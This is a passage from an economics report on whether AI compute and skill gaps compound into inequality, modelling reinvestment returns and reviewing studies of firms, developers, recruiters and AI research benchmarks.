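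The ratings may exaggerate that advantage, because the same transcript supplies both the expertise rating and the measure of success. One sign of expertise is that the user corrects Claude more often than Claude corrects the user. If a session goes badly for reasons unrelated to expertise, the user may look confused and receive a lower rating. Testing users' expertise before the session would avoid this problem.

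Expert users also get more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, against 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Most of that fivefold difference in output comes from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 13 per cent more output, or about 63 per cent more for an expert than for a novice. A large token budget is still probably more useful to someone who can direct an agent through a long task, so giving a novice and an expert the same budget would probably leave the expert further ahead.

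### Does practice make users better?

The skills that separate strong users from weak ones might come from using AI. Economists call this learning by doing, and it would make early access valuable in itself. Anthropic's March 2026 report on Claude found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded in their conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among conversations on the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work.

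Anthropic's summary reports a 10 per cent higher success rate, which appears to be the 5-point gap expressed as a proportion. Axios' *America's next class war* repeated that figure and described "a skills gap hardening into a class gap". Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that the analysis shows people can develop skills that get more value out of AI. But the report only measures the size of the gap in one week of February, and it offers several explanations for it.

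People who had used Claude for longer were more likely to refine their work with it over several rounds and less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction. They may have learned to question a first answer, but the pattern could also arise if patient, methodical people had signed up first.

Longer-standing users were 7 points more likely than newcomers to use Claude for work. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and start-up fundraising, while newcomers asked for haikus and sports scores. The gap's drop from 5 points to 3 suggests that choice of task accounts for a good part of it. But people doing the same task can still differ in what they know. A financial analyst and a student might both ask Claude to value a company, but the analyst knows what a sensible answer looks like. Anthropic's study of coding sessions suggests that such knowledge can matter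 more than a gap of 4 points.

Survivorship could produce the whole gap even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 200 people sign up. Half have work that suits Claude and succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the other half succeed 60 per cent of the time, so the average is 70 per cent. Six months later, 70 people from the first group and 30 from the second still use Claude. Their average is 74 per cent, so users appear to have improved by 4 points, although each person succeeds as often as before.

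The comparison could also hide real learning because Anthropic measures experience by time since sign-up. It counts someone who opened an account a year ago and used it twice as experienced, and a new customer who has used ChatGPT daily for three years as a beginner, so the groups are more alike than their labels suggest. Another flaw is that Claude judges whether each conversation succeeded, and it may be more likely to rate one a success when the user explains clearly what they want.

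Anthropic could settle part of the question with records it presumably already has. It could measure survivorship by comparing the first-month success rates of people who later left with those of people who stayed. It could look for learning by following the same users from their first month onwards. That would remove constant differences between people, but Claude also improves over the same months. A user who succeeds more often in June than in January may just have a better model, so the comparison would have to use the same version throughout.

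A randomised waiting list would be better still. When a company introduces a new kind of agent, it could give half of the applicants access at once and the other half six months later, then set everyone the same tasks with the same model. The test would have to include people in the first group who had stopped using the agent, to avoid reintroducing survivorship bias. If the first group did better, the extra months of access would be the cause.

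Until somebody runs such a test, the best experimental evidence on practice is indirect and discouraging. In Anand and Idan's experiment, an extra hour a day made no difference. But three days is a short time to learn a skill, and the students had no feedback on how well they were using ChatGPT. Developers who test their code get that feedback constantly and may learn much faster.

### Narrower performance and wider pay

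AI could make workers perform more equally without making their pay more equal. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger accepts the results of the experiments but argues that people have drawn too much from them, mainly because the experiments give everyone the same task, while people in real jobs do different ones. If AI greatly raises the output of lawyers and programmers but barely changes the work of cleaners and waiters, pay could become more unequal across the economy even as lawyers perform more equally with one another.

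Seniority creates a similar problem within an occupation. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. An experiment in which both draft memos might show that the associate gains more, but the firm's partners would care more about how many associates they still need. Lichtinger distinguishes augmentation, where AI helps a worker do a task, from automation, where the firm no longer gives the task to a worker. Researchers who give people a tool and measure their output can observe only augmentation.

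The customer-support figures show how AI can narrow gaps among employed workers while others lose their jobs. Suppose ten workers each resolve 20 issues a day, for a total of 200. If AI raises their output by 15 per cent, nine of them can resolve 207. If the company has only 200 issues a day and dismisses one novice, the remaining nine may well have more equal performance and wages than the original ten. A comparison of people still in work would leave out the dismissed novice, who now has no wage.

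There is some evidence that AI adoption reduces junior employment. In earlier research, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms chose whether to adopt AI, and some adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. If AI caused the decline, juniors could lose the most from its adoption even if every experiment showed that they benefited most from using it.

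The most expensive compute goes disproportionately to work that already pays well, which fits Lichtinger's point about occupations. In Anthropic's March report, users chose the top model class, Opus, for 34 per cent of software developers' tasks but only 12 per cent of tutors' tasks. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task normally pays, and by 2.8 points among API customers. People may choose Opus for well-paid work because it helps more there, or because they can more easily justify the cost.

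Lichtinger also describes how AI could make pay more equal. Expertise makes experts more productive, but it also keeps other people out of their occupation. If AI lets someone with less training do an accountant's work, more people will compete for accounting jobs and the pay of existing accountants may fall. In Lichtinger and Hosseini's model of the whole economy, the productivity gains from AI tend to widen wage differences, while the lower barriers to entry tend to narrow them. Lichtinger leaves open which effect will be larger and expects the answer to vary between occupations. The narrowing effect also depends on whether newcomers can afford the AI that makes up for their missing training.

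## How could a gap in compute feed on itself?

An analyst whose agents bring in extra money can spend some of it on more agents. Whether this widens her lead over a rival with a smaller budget depends mainly on how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish. A simple model, with values invented for illustration, shows why.

Suppose a user who spends c on compute in one period earns k·cᵝ from it, and puts a share s of those earnings into compute for the next period. Spending in the next period is then

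s·k·cᵝ

The letter k stands for how much a user earns from a given amount of compute, which depends on the user's skill, data and customers. The exponent β is the elasticity of earnings with respect to compute, so spending 1 per cent more raises earnings by about β per cent. Doubling spending raises earnings by 23 per cent if β is 0.3, and by 114 per cent if β is 1.1.

If two users have the same s and k, and one spends $1,000 while the other spends $10, the first user's next budget will be 100ᵝ times the second's, because s and k cancel out. The logarithm of the spending ratio is therefore multiplied by β each period.

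| Heavier user's spending, relative to the lighter user's | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one period | 4.0 | 40 | 100 | 158 |
| After two periods | 1.5 | 19 | 100 | 263 |
| After three periods | 1.1 | 11 | 100 | 459 |

At β = 0.3, the heavier user earns only four times as much from a hundred times the compute. The lighter user earns 25 times as much from each dollar and soon catches up. Reinvestment widens the gap only if β is above 1, meaning the heavier user earns more per dollar.

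A β above 1 also creates a tipping point. Suppose s and k are set so that a user who spends $1,000 earns just enough to spend $1,000 again. With β = 1.1, a user who starts at $2,000 can spend $2,144 in the next period and $2,313 in the one after, while a user who starts at $500 drops to $467 and then $432. With β = 0.3, both move towards $1,000.

### When one user gets more from the same compute

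The gap doesn't close completely if one user has a permanently higher k. With β below 1, each user's spending settles at (s·k)^(1/(1 − β)). If β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.43, so a user with twice the k ends up spending 2.7 times as much. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 5, and the same user ends up spending 32 times as much.

If the two users start with equal budgets and β is 0.3, the ratio between their budgets rises from 1 to 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6, then levels off at 2.7. Someone who saw only the first few periods could wrongly conclude that the gap will grow forever.

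The gap can keep growing if k rises with use. Suppose the heavier user's k grows by 10 per cent a period relative to the lighter user's. With β = 0.3, the ratio between their budgets eventually grows by about 15 per cent a period, without limit. Returns to extra compute still diminish within each period, but the heavier user's ability to use compute improves faster than the lighter user's.

### How large is β likely to be?

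The closest thing to a measurement of β comes from Merali's study of translators, whose earnings per minute rose by 16.1 per cent with each tenfold increase in their model's training compute. That is an elasticity of about 0.065 (10^0.065 ≈ 1.161). If β were that small, a hundredfold gap would shrink to 1.35-fold after one period and almost disappear after two.

This estimate is rough. Translators don't pay for training compute, and a model trained with ten times as much might cost its users only three times as much to run. The same gain would then imply a β of about 0.14. The experiment also covered only one trade and used models from 2024 or earlier. Everyone translated the same number of short texts, so nobody could use a better model to take on more work.

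Even among these translators, the elasticity varied. With a model trained on ten times the compute, the slower half took 21.1 per cent less time and the faster half 4.9 per cent less. Those savings imply elasticities of about 0.10 and 0.02, counting only speed. In Merali's later experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, the equivalent figure was about 0.03, with wide uncertainty.

Someone who can hand whole tasks to agents may have a much higher β, up to a point. The analyst with forty agents can check only twenty reports a week. If each report uses $50 of compute, β is 1 up to $1,000 a week, because doubling his budget doubles his output. Above $1,000, β is 0, because he can't check any more reports. A user spending $1,000 would produce ten times as much as one spending $100, but the same amount as one spending $10,000.

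Checking is one of several bottlenecks that lower β. Clients may want only a few reports, or pay less for each one as the supply grows. Users can also make a good model's work worse, as Merali's participants did when they edited strong drafts. Where performance has a ceiling, the better-equipped user eventually can't improve any further. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this argument about expensive and cheap models, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) finds that the gap narrows in a similar way in a model of training budgets.

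### Reinvested profit

Profit can pay for more compute directly. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes this loop among AI developers: compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next generation of infrastructure. A developer can sell one model to millions of people, so a small improvement may bring in a lot of revenue. Most users sell their own work to a limited number of clients, and their returns probably diminish sooner.

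The most relevant evidence on firms that use AI is about employment. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) report that the third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had 10.2 per cent more staff over the two years after adoption than they otherwise would have, with no detectable change among adopters that spent less. Hiring could ease the checking bottleneck, since more people can supervise more agents. But the firms that adopted AI were already growing faster, and having more staff doesn't necessarily mean making more profit. The study also groups firms by their AI spending in the first three months, so the result doesn't show that growth later paid for more AI.

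*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that AI's productivity gains did not come mainly from firms investing in more capital. This is only weak evidence against the reinvestment route, because firms usually treat tokens and subscriptions as running costs rather than capital.

Reinvestment matters less if users can borrow or draw on savings. When β is below 1, a user makes the most profit by spending a share β of her earnings from compute on compute. If β is 0.3, she spends 30 cents of every dollar earned, and any further dollar spent on compute brings in less than a dollar. Savings let her start at that level immediately. Without them, she has to work up to it by reinvesting, which delays her but doesn't leave her behind permanently.

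### Outside wealth

A rich user can stay ahead without a feedback loop. Suppose two users have the same skills, with β = 0.3 and s·k = 10. If they funded their compute only from what it earned them, both would settle at spending $27 a month on it. If one also adds $2,000 a month from another business and the other adds $20 from her salary, they settle at about $2,100 and $53, and the gap stays at about fortyfold.

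The evidence for this route is stronger than for any of the loops, because it requires only that some people have more money or a more generous employer than others. Many of the largest buyers of AI are venture-backed companies, which can spend investors' money on compute before they make a profit.

### Employers and investors who favour heavy users

Outside money becomes part of a loop if heavy AI use helps people get more of it. A worker who has practised with agents might get a job at a firm with a large token budget, practise more there, and then move to a firm with a larger one.

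*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) tested the hiring step with 1,725 recruiters, mostly in Britain and the United States. The recruiters compared pairs of fictitious CVs for jobs as office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers, and chose which candidate they would interview. Adding AI skills to randomly chosen CVs raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points.

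Recruiters who often used AI rewarded AI skills much more than those who seldom did. If such recruiters tend to work at firms that spend heavily on AI, skilled users could concentrate at the firms with the most compute.

The experiment provides less support for the rest of the loop. The CVs listed skills, such as automating reports or writing prompts, but not how much compute the candidate had used. Claiming AI skills helped nearly as much as having a certificate, so someone who had practised on a free plan could benefit too. AI skills also partly or fully made up for being older or having less education. Office assistants without a degree gained the most, up to 25 points with a university certificate in AI. To that extent, employers' interest in AI skills narrows existing gaps.

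The only evidence that using a lot of AI attracts investors is that venture-backed companies spend heavily on it. Investors may favour such companies, but the companies may also spend more on AI because they have investors' money.

### Skills, data and workflows

Learning by doing would raise k. Anthropic suggests that the benefits of early adoption "may be self-reinforcing" if people acquire the skills they need through use. However, its comparison of newer and longer-standing users can't separate learning from differences in who adopted AI early and who kept using it. Even if learning explained the whole 10 per cent difference in success rates, and earnings rose in proportion to success, the lasting difference in spending would be only about 15 per cent with β = 0.3. For the gap to keep growing, experienced users would have to keep learning faster than newcomers. Sharp and colleagues expect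 specialised technical skill to matter less over time as people become able to delegate complex work in ordinary language.

Data could provide a longer-lasting advantage. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, the agents improve its service, and the better service attracts customers who supply more data. Smaller rivals can't buy that data if the firm keeps it private. The mechanism is plausible, particularly for firms that repeatedly serve the same kind of customer. Measuring it would require tracking how much an agent improves with each batch of customer data.

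Workflows are easier to copy. In a field experiment with start-ups, described in the blog post *The Mapping Problem*, both groups received a $25,000 package that included API credits and tools, as well as weekly technical training. Only the treated group attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The experiment therefore tested whether firms could get more from the same compute, which is a change in k. Start-ups that were already doing well gained no more from the workshops than the others, nor did those with technical founders. A firm that discovers a good workflow may therefore lose its lead once others hear about it.

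### Volume discounts and priority access

Discounts let heavy users get more compute for each dollar, which effectively raises β. If a provider cuts its price per token by 10 per cent every time a customer's spending doubles, doubling the budget buys 2.22 times as many tokens, and β rises from 0.3 to 0.35. A discount like that could push β above 1 only if the returns to tokens were already close to proportional.

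Rich users can buy an advantage through priority access, but its price per unit can rise steeply instead of falling. Many engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis were willing to pay six times the usual price for a mode of Claude that ran 2.5 times as fast, because the speed let them stay absorbed in their work. The firm was reluctant to adopt a newer model that didn't yet have a fast mode. If engineers' earnings rose in proportion to the model's speed, β would be about 0.5.

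Providers can also decide whom to serve. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) warns that AI companies could use price, speed or quality to favour their own applications over those of competing customers. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. This case shows that a provider can take away an advantage, but not that providers reward heavy use. Losing Claude did more damage to Windsurf than it would have done to a casual user, because Windsurf's whole business depended on AI models.

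### Winner-take-most markets

When users compete for a single prize, the exponent r in the contest formula takes the place of β. If one side spends twice as much as the other, it can expect to win 2ʳ times as much. If both sides reinvest the same share of their expected winnings, a twofold gap grows to fourfold and then 16-fold when r is 2, and shrinks to 1.2-fold and then 1.06-fold when r is 0.3.

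When r is 1, an existing gap neither widens nor closes on average, but luck can create one. Suppose two analysts spend $1,000 each and compete for a contract. The winner spends $1,000 of the fee on extra compute, which gives her a 67 per cent chance of winning the next contract. If she wins that too and does the same again, her chance rises to 75 per cent. The first win was luck, but it made each later win more likely, so the advantage compounds. How often this happens depends on the value of r in real markets.

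Some markets weaken a leader's advantage by revealing what the leader has learned. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) simulated markets in which neural networks learned to forecast an asset's returns and traded on their forecasts. As more traders switched to a stronger network, the benefit of switching fell by 44 per cent. The traders' orders moved the price, which revealed part of their analysis to everyone else. Extra computation then helped a trader only to the extent that it revealed more than the price and the trader's own private information already did.

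Shimao found a related pattern in historical data on American companies. He forecast quarterly earnings with a simple statistical model and a more sophisticated one, then added the current share price and two other pieces of market information to each. Across 58,807 forecasts, this reduced the simple model's errors by 0.60 per cent and the sophisticated model's by 0.14 per cent. The effects are small, but the market information improved the weaker model's forecasts more.

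Trading reveals private analysis unusually quickly. By contrast, a law firm can use the same AI-written argument in several cases before its rivals notice, and a consultant's client may keep a report secret.

### AI that improves its user's AI

Users can also spend compute improving the AI they use, for instance by having agents test prompts, rewrite a harness or fine-tune a small open-weight model. This raises k, and the extra earnings can pay for another round of improvements. If the improved AI is also better at finding further improvements, k may keep rising.

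*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which the AI sector can replace its own workers with AI. At first this makes no difference to wages or total output. Once the rest of the economy has fully adopted AI, growth continues only if the AI sector can use AI itself, in which case wage inequality also keeps widening. The model covers inequality between workers' wages, not between users with large and small budgets.

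The best evidence on how well AI can do this kind of work comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. It was designed to measure skill at designing experiments separately from skill at coding. In each run, the model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt served as the baseline.

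The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average cost was $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before.

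By this measure, using an older model has therefore become a greater disadvantage. At the earlier rate, a user whose model was six months out of date needed about 1.35 times as much chip time to reach the same score. That user now needs four times as much. Final scores, however, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. With the full 40 hours, a model six months newer would score about a third higher, measured from a deliberately weak baseline. So the newest model is a much larger advantage for someone trying to reach a fixed target with little chip time than for someone trying to get the best possible result.

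Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether spending more could replace a newer model. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised the total cost by 53 per cent and made it 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute. The implied elasticity is about 0.76, far higher than Merali's, though it is for research efficiency rather than earnings. But the 95 per cent interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be a loss or a gain large enough for an elasticity above 1. The extra thinking was equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress in models, and Opus 5.5 achieved similar efficiency for less money.

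TasteVal measures only one turn of the loop, since the models the experiments produced didn't go on to design the next experiments. Later turns may achieve less. None of 540 model submissions contained a component new to the research literature, though none of the human experts' submissions did either. The tasks were also easy to score, unlike much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

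METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what happens as spending on a single problem grows. In July, it reported six expensive runs by AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents did better than people at first, but fell behind once spending passed a point between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no real improvements.

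According to METR, running a successful agent twice doesn't double the gain, because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found them, further spending on the same agent achieves little, which implies a β well below 1 at large budgets. But a better model can find improvements that an older one missed, and METR's runs used models released before Opus 5.5. Most of the cost came from running experiments rather than from tokens. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, but doubts that a better one would change the crossing point dramatically.

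A firm's ability to run this loop also depends on whether it controls the model. A firm that pays to use Claude can improve its prompts, its harness and any open-weight models it uses, but Anthropic can use what its agents discover to improve Claude itself. The firm and its rivals get those improvements at the same time, when Anthropic releases the next version, so the improvements may widen the gap between developers and users much more than the gap among users.

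## Are heavy users of AI pulling away from the rest?

American firms that spent heavily on AI when they first adopted it have since increased their staff faster than comparable firms. The best evidence comes from Kharazian and colleagues, who matched Ramp's payment records to monthly staff numbers for 21,559 firms between January 2021 and February 2026. The company Revelio Labs estimated the staff numbers from public online career profiles.

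In this study, a firm counts as adopting AI in the first of three consecutive months in which it pays AI vendors at least $100. Adopters in the top third for spending per employee over those three months are "high-intensity", and the rest are "low-intensity". The staff figures below are from just before adoption for adopters and from December 2024 for the other firms.

| | Never adopted | Low intensity | High intensity |
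|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median staff growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |

The 10.2 per cent gain in staff at high-intensity firms, relative to comparable firms, is an average over the two years after adoption. The gain in entry-level staff was 12 per cent, and low-intensity firms showed no detectable change in either. The high-intensity firms' lead widened from 2 per cent after three months to 7 per cent after six, 21 after twelve and 32 after eighteen. The estimate for month 24 is 57 per cent, but it is very uncertain because few firms had adopted early enough to contribute to it.

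Heavy spenders also tended to remain heavy spenders, which Ramp's monthly medians can't show. When Kharazian and colleagues tested ways of measuring intensity, they found that spending in the first three months correlated closely with spending two years later.

### Did AI cause the growth?

Firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than other firms, so comparing them with firms that never adopted it would credit AI with growth that began before adoption. Kharazian and colleagues instead compared each adopter with firms that adopted later, at a similar intensity, and adjusted for sector. If one firm starts paying for AI in January 2024 and another in January 2025, the second firm's growth during 2024 is an estimate of how the first would have grown without AI. The second firm leaves the comparison group in January 2025 because it then has AI too.

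This works only if both kinds of firm would otherwise have grown alike. Kharazian and colleagues checked each of the eleven months before adoption for statistically significant differences. They found none for low-intensity firms, but found differences in three months for high-intensity firms. Chance alone would produce about one such month in twenty, although neighbouring months are so similar that one fluke can affect several. The evidence that firms would have grown alike is therefore weakest for the group with the large effect. In the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, the check found no significant differences, and high-intensity firms gained 13.4 per cent. No other sector showed a significant gain.

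Funding could still explain much of the result. Suppose a start-up raises $5 million in March, buys AI tools in April and hires ten people over the following year. A firm that adopts AI a year later may also raise its money a year later, so comparing the two firms' hiring could make an effect of funding look like an effect of AI. Venture capital backed 34 per cent of adopters and 9.5 per cent of firms that never adopted. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* adds that knowing who a firm's investors are helps more in predicting whether it will adopt AI than knowing its sector. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that staff numbers took six to twelve months to rise because firms had to learn to use AI well. New funding could produce the same delay, because recruiting takes time. Comparing firms that raised similar amounts in the same month would help to separate the effect of AI from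 that of funding.

Part of the lead's growth from 2 to 57 per cent may also reflect differences between early and late adopters. The data end in February 2026, so only firms that had adopted by February 2024 have a full two years of results, while later adopters contribute only to the early months. Firms also leave the sample if they close or shrink below five employees, so the study describes firms that survived and can't show whether spending heavily on AI makes survival more likely.

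Ramp concludes that AI brings growth only above a minimum level of spending. This is hard to establish because the method compares firms only within the high-intensity and low-intensity groups, and the two groups differ in much besides spending. A firm with five employees that barely meets the $100 minimum spends $20 per employee, while a firm with 200 employees could meet it at 50 cents per employee, so the high-intensity label partly reflects small size. At the average sizes in the table, a high-intensity firm would spend about $900 a month in total and a low-intensity one about $540. A gain of 10.2 per cent at a firm of 27 people is fewer than three extra employees.

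Even the high-intensity firms were spending very little by the standards of late 2026. Their average of $33.67 per employee is about twice what the median paying firm on Ramp spent in October, and one three-hundredth of what the top 1 per cent spent. The study compares firms that had barely started with firms that had bought most of their staff a subscription or a little more. These data can't show whether spending $10,000 per employee gives a firm any lead over one spending $34.

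### Staff, revenue and profit

A firm can add staff without each worker producing more. If its staff grows by 10 per cent and its sales by 8 per cent, its sales per employee fall. Staff numbers also leave out freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's data to study firms that had hired through online marketplaces such as Upwork before ChatGPT appeared. The firms that had relied most on these marketplaces added only 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar cut from freelance work. Some may have hired employees to replace freelancers, but that can't account for much of the growth in staff, since the marketplaces took only 0.66 per cent of such firms' spending in late 2021.

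The rise in entry-level staff could easily come from a few hundred start-ups hiring juniors while larger employers hire fewer. The high-intensity firms in the Ramp study employed about 16,500 entry-level staff in total, so 12 per cent more is about 2,000 jobs. A rise of that size could be consistent with two findings that seem to contradict it. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, and Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent from 2024.

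Revenue is closer to what people mean by pulling ahead. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked the financial accounts of American public companies to their use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion, against $210 million for the median company without a ChatGPT Enterprise account. Companies that had accumulated more spending per employee on things like management, marketing and administration by 2021 were more likely to adopt it in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT can't explain that difference in spending, because it did not exist in 2021.

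Among adopters, the companies that generated the most tokens per employee also tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee, even compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. Heavy use may have made them more productive, or the most productive companies may have been readier to use AI. Chatterji and colleagues tried to predict use from companies' earlier revenue per employee, and found no meaningful link with tokens and only imprecise links with other measures of use. AI may therefore have caused some of the difference, but this result doesn't show that it did. Companies without a ChatGPT account may have been using Claude or Gemini.

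Other studies of revenue and profit give less reason to think that AI has put its users ahead. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The study acknowledges that AI may appeal most to companies outside the technology sector whose workers are less productive. If so, the comparison could hide a real benefit, because the companies that gained were less productive to begin with.

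*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 American financial institutions, found that banks that adopted generative AI performed better than banks that did not, but that adoption itself lowered their return on equity by an estimated 4.28 percentage points. The study attributes the loss to the cost of integrating a new technology. A bank earning 12 per cent on its equity would drop below 8 per cent, which seems far too much for AI costs alone, so something else probably also lowered the adopters' returns at about the same time. Still, the result shows how heavy users could be ahead of everyone else while AI was, for the moment, setting them back.

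Leading firms were pulling away from the rest long before heavy use of AI. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, then economists at the OECD, found in *The Best versus the Rest* (2016) that since 2001, productivity had grown much faster at the world's most productive firms than at other firms. If those leaders have also become the heaviest users of AI, the old trend could continue and look like an effect of AI. To separate the two, researchers would need to show that the gap began to widen faster after firms adopted AI, and the measures of revenue and profit above are too rough to show this.

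### A company with no token limits

Studies within a single company can follow people in more detail. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double the developers' output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes and colleagues approve. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

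This company is an unusually useful case because it gave every developer the same access, with no limit on tokens, and their use still varied widely. Compared with developers who never adopted the tools, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their pull requests, average users gained between 5 and 26 per cent, and light users gained nothing.

The heavy users' gain was nearly as large in the first month after adoption as in the ninth, which looks much more like a steady gap than a compounding advantage. AI use may not have caused the gap, because He and colleagues sorted developers by how much they used AI after adopting it. A developer with a large project to finish would write more code and use more AI. Early adopters were also far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools.

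He and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their main estimate by comparing each developer's output with the same person's earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. They attribute a gain of about 46 per cent to AI by April 2026. Adopting the tools raised output by roughly 12 per cent, and most of the rest was associated with how much AI-written code a developer had already accumulated. This pattern is consistent with learning by doing, but it is also partly automatic, since anyone who produces more code with AI accumulates more AI-written code. Stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 to 18 per cent, though the higher estimate was not statistically significant.

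The company's spending gives a rough idea of how quickly returns diminish. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If the extra spending caused all of the extra pull requests, the elasticity would be about 0.18 (20^0.18 ≈ 1.7). Developers were also switching to Claude Code from Cursor, another AI tool, over those months, so total spending on AI probably grew less than twentyfold and the true elasticity may be higher. It would have to be more than five times this estimate for reinvestment alone to widen a gap. Reinvestment also depends on earnings, which pull requests don't measure.

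Extra work for colleagues offset some of the heavy users' gain. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to check. The company responded by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that software reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

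The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, so quality did not visibly suffer. But the reversal rate misses mistakes that nobody notices quickly. If the new code is harder to maintain, it will make later work harder for everyone at the company, including the light users who wrote little of it.

Junior, senior and staff engineers had similar gains from AI, and managers had the largest, perhaps because AI let them return to writing code. At the companies that Chatterji and colleagues studied, early-career employees who used ChatGPT sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, and executives sent fewer. So heavy users in a workplace are not always the people who were already ahead.

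### From more code to more software

A pull request needs further work before it becomes a product that somebody wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at six points in this process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish an assigned task alone. Many people who appear not to use AI may use it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

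| Measure of output | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

A developer who writes 17 times as much code puts out only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value of 0 would mean that it can't at all.

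A simplified version with one stage shows what that number implies for unequal users. Let A be the amount of work that AI does and H the amount that people do, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. Output is then

(½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, almost the most that raising A alone can achieve. A developer with the tenfold increase would therefore have five times as much AI as a rival whose A had doubled, but would produce only 4 per cent more. The real process has several stages, and the equal weights are an assumption, but when people are the bottleneck, the gap in results will still be far smaller than the gap in compute.

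A richer firm can ease the bottleneck by hiring more reviewers or by automating their work, as He and colleagues' company did. If Kharazian and colleagues are right that AI led high-intensity firms to hire, the need for reviewers could be one reason. The advantage would then come from having money for people as well as compute.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new applications have appeared since mid-2025 in all but SourceForge, where little changed. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share didn't gain even a modest number of users. Developers seem to be competing for a fixed amount of attention, so when one developer gains users, another may lose them. The data don't show whether heavier users of AI are winning that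 competition.

AI also increased activity by a larger percentage among less active developers than among more active ones, which would narrow the gap between them. The study's main weakness is that it covers public projects and consumer marketplaces but not the internal and business software on which many of Ramp's heaviest spenders probably work. It also doesn't measure quality directly, even though one excellent release can be worth more than ten mediocre ones.

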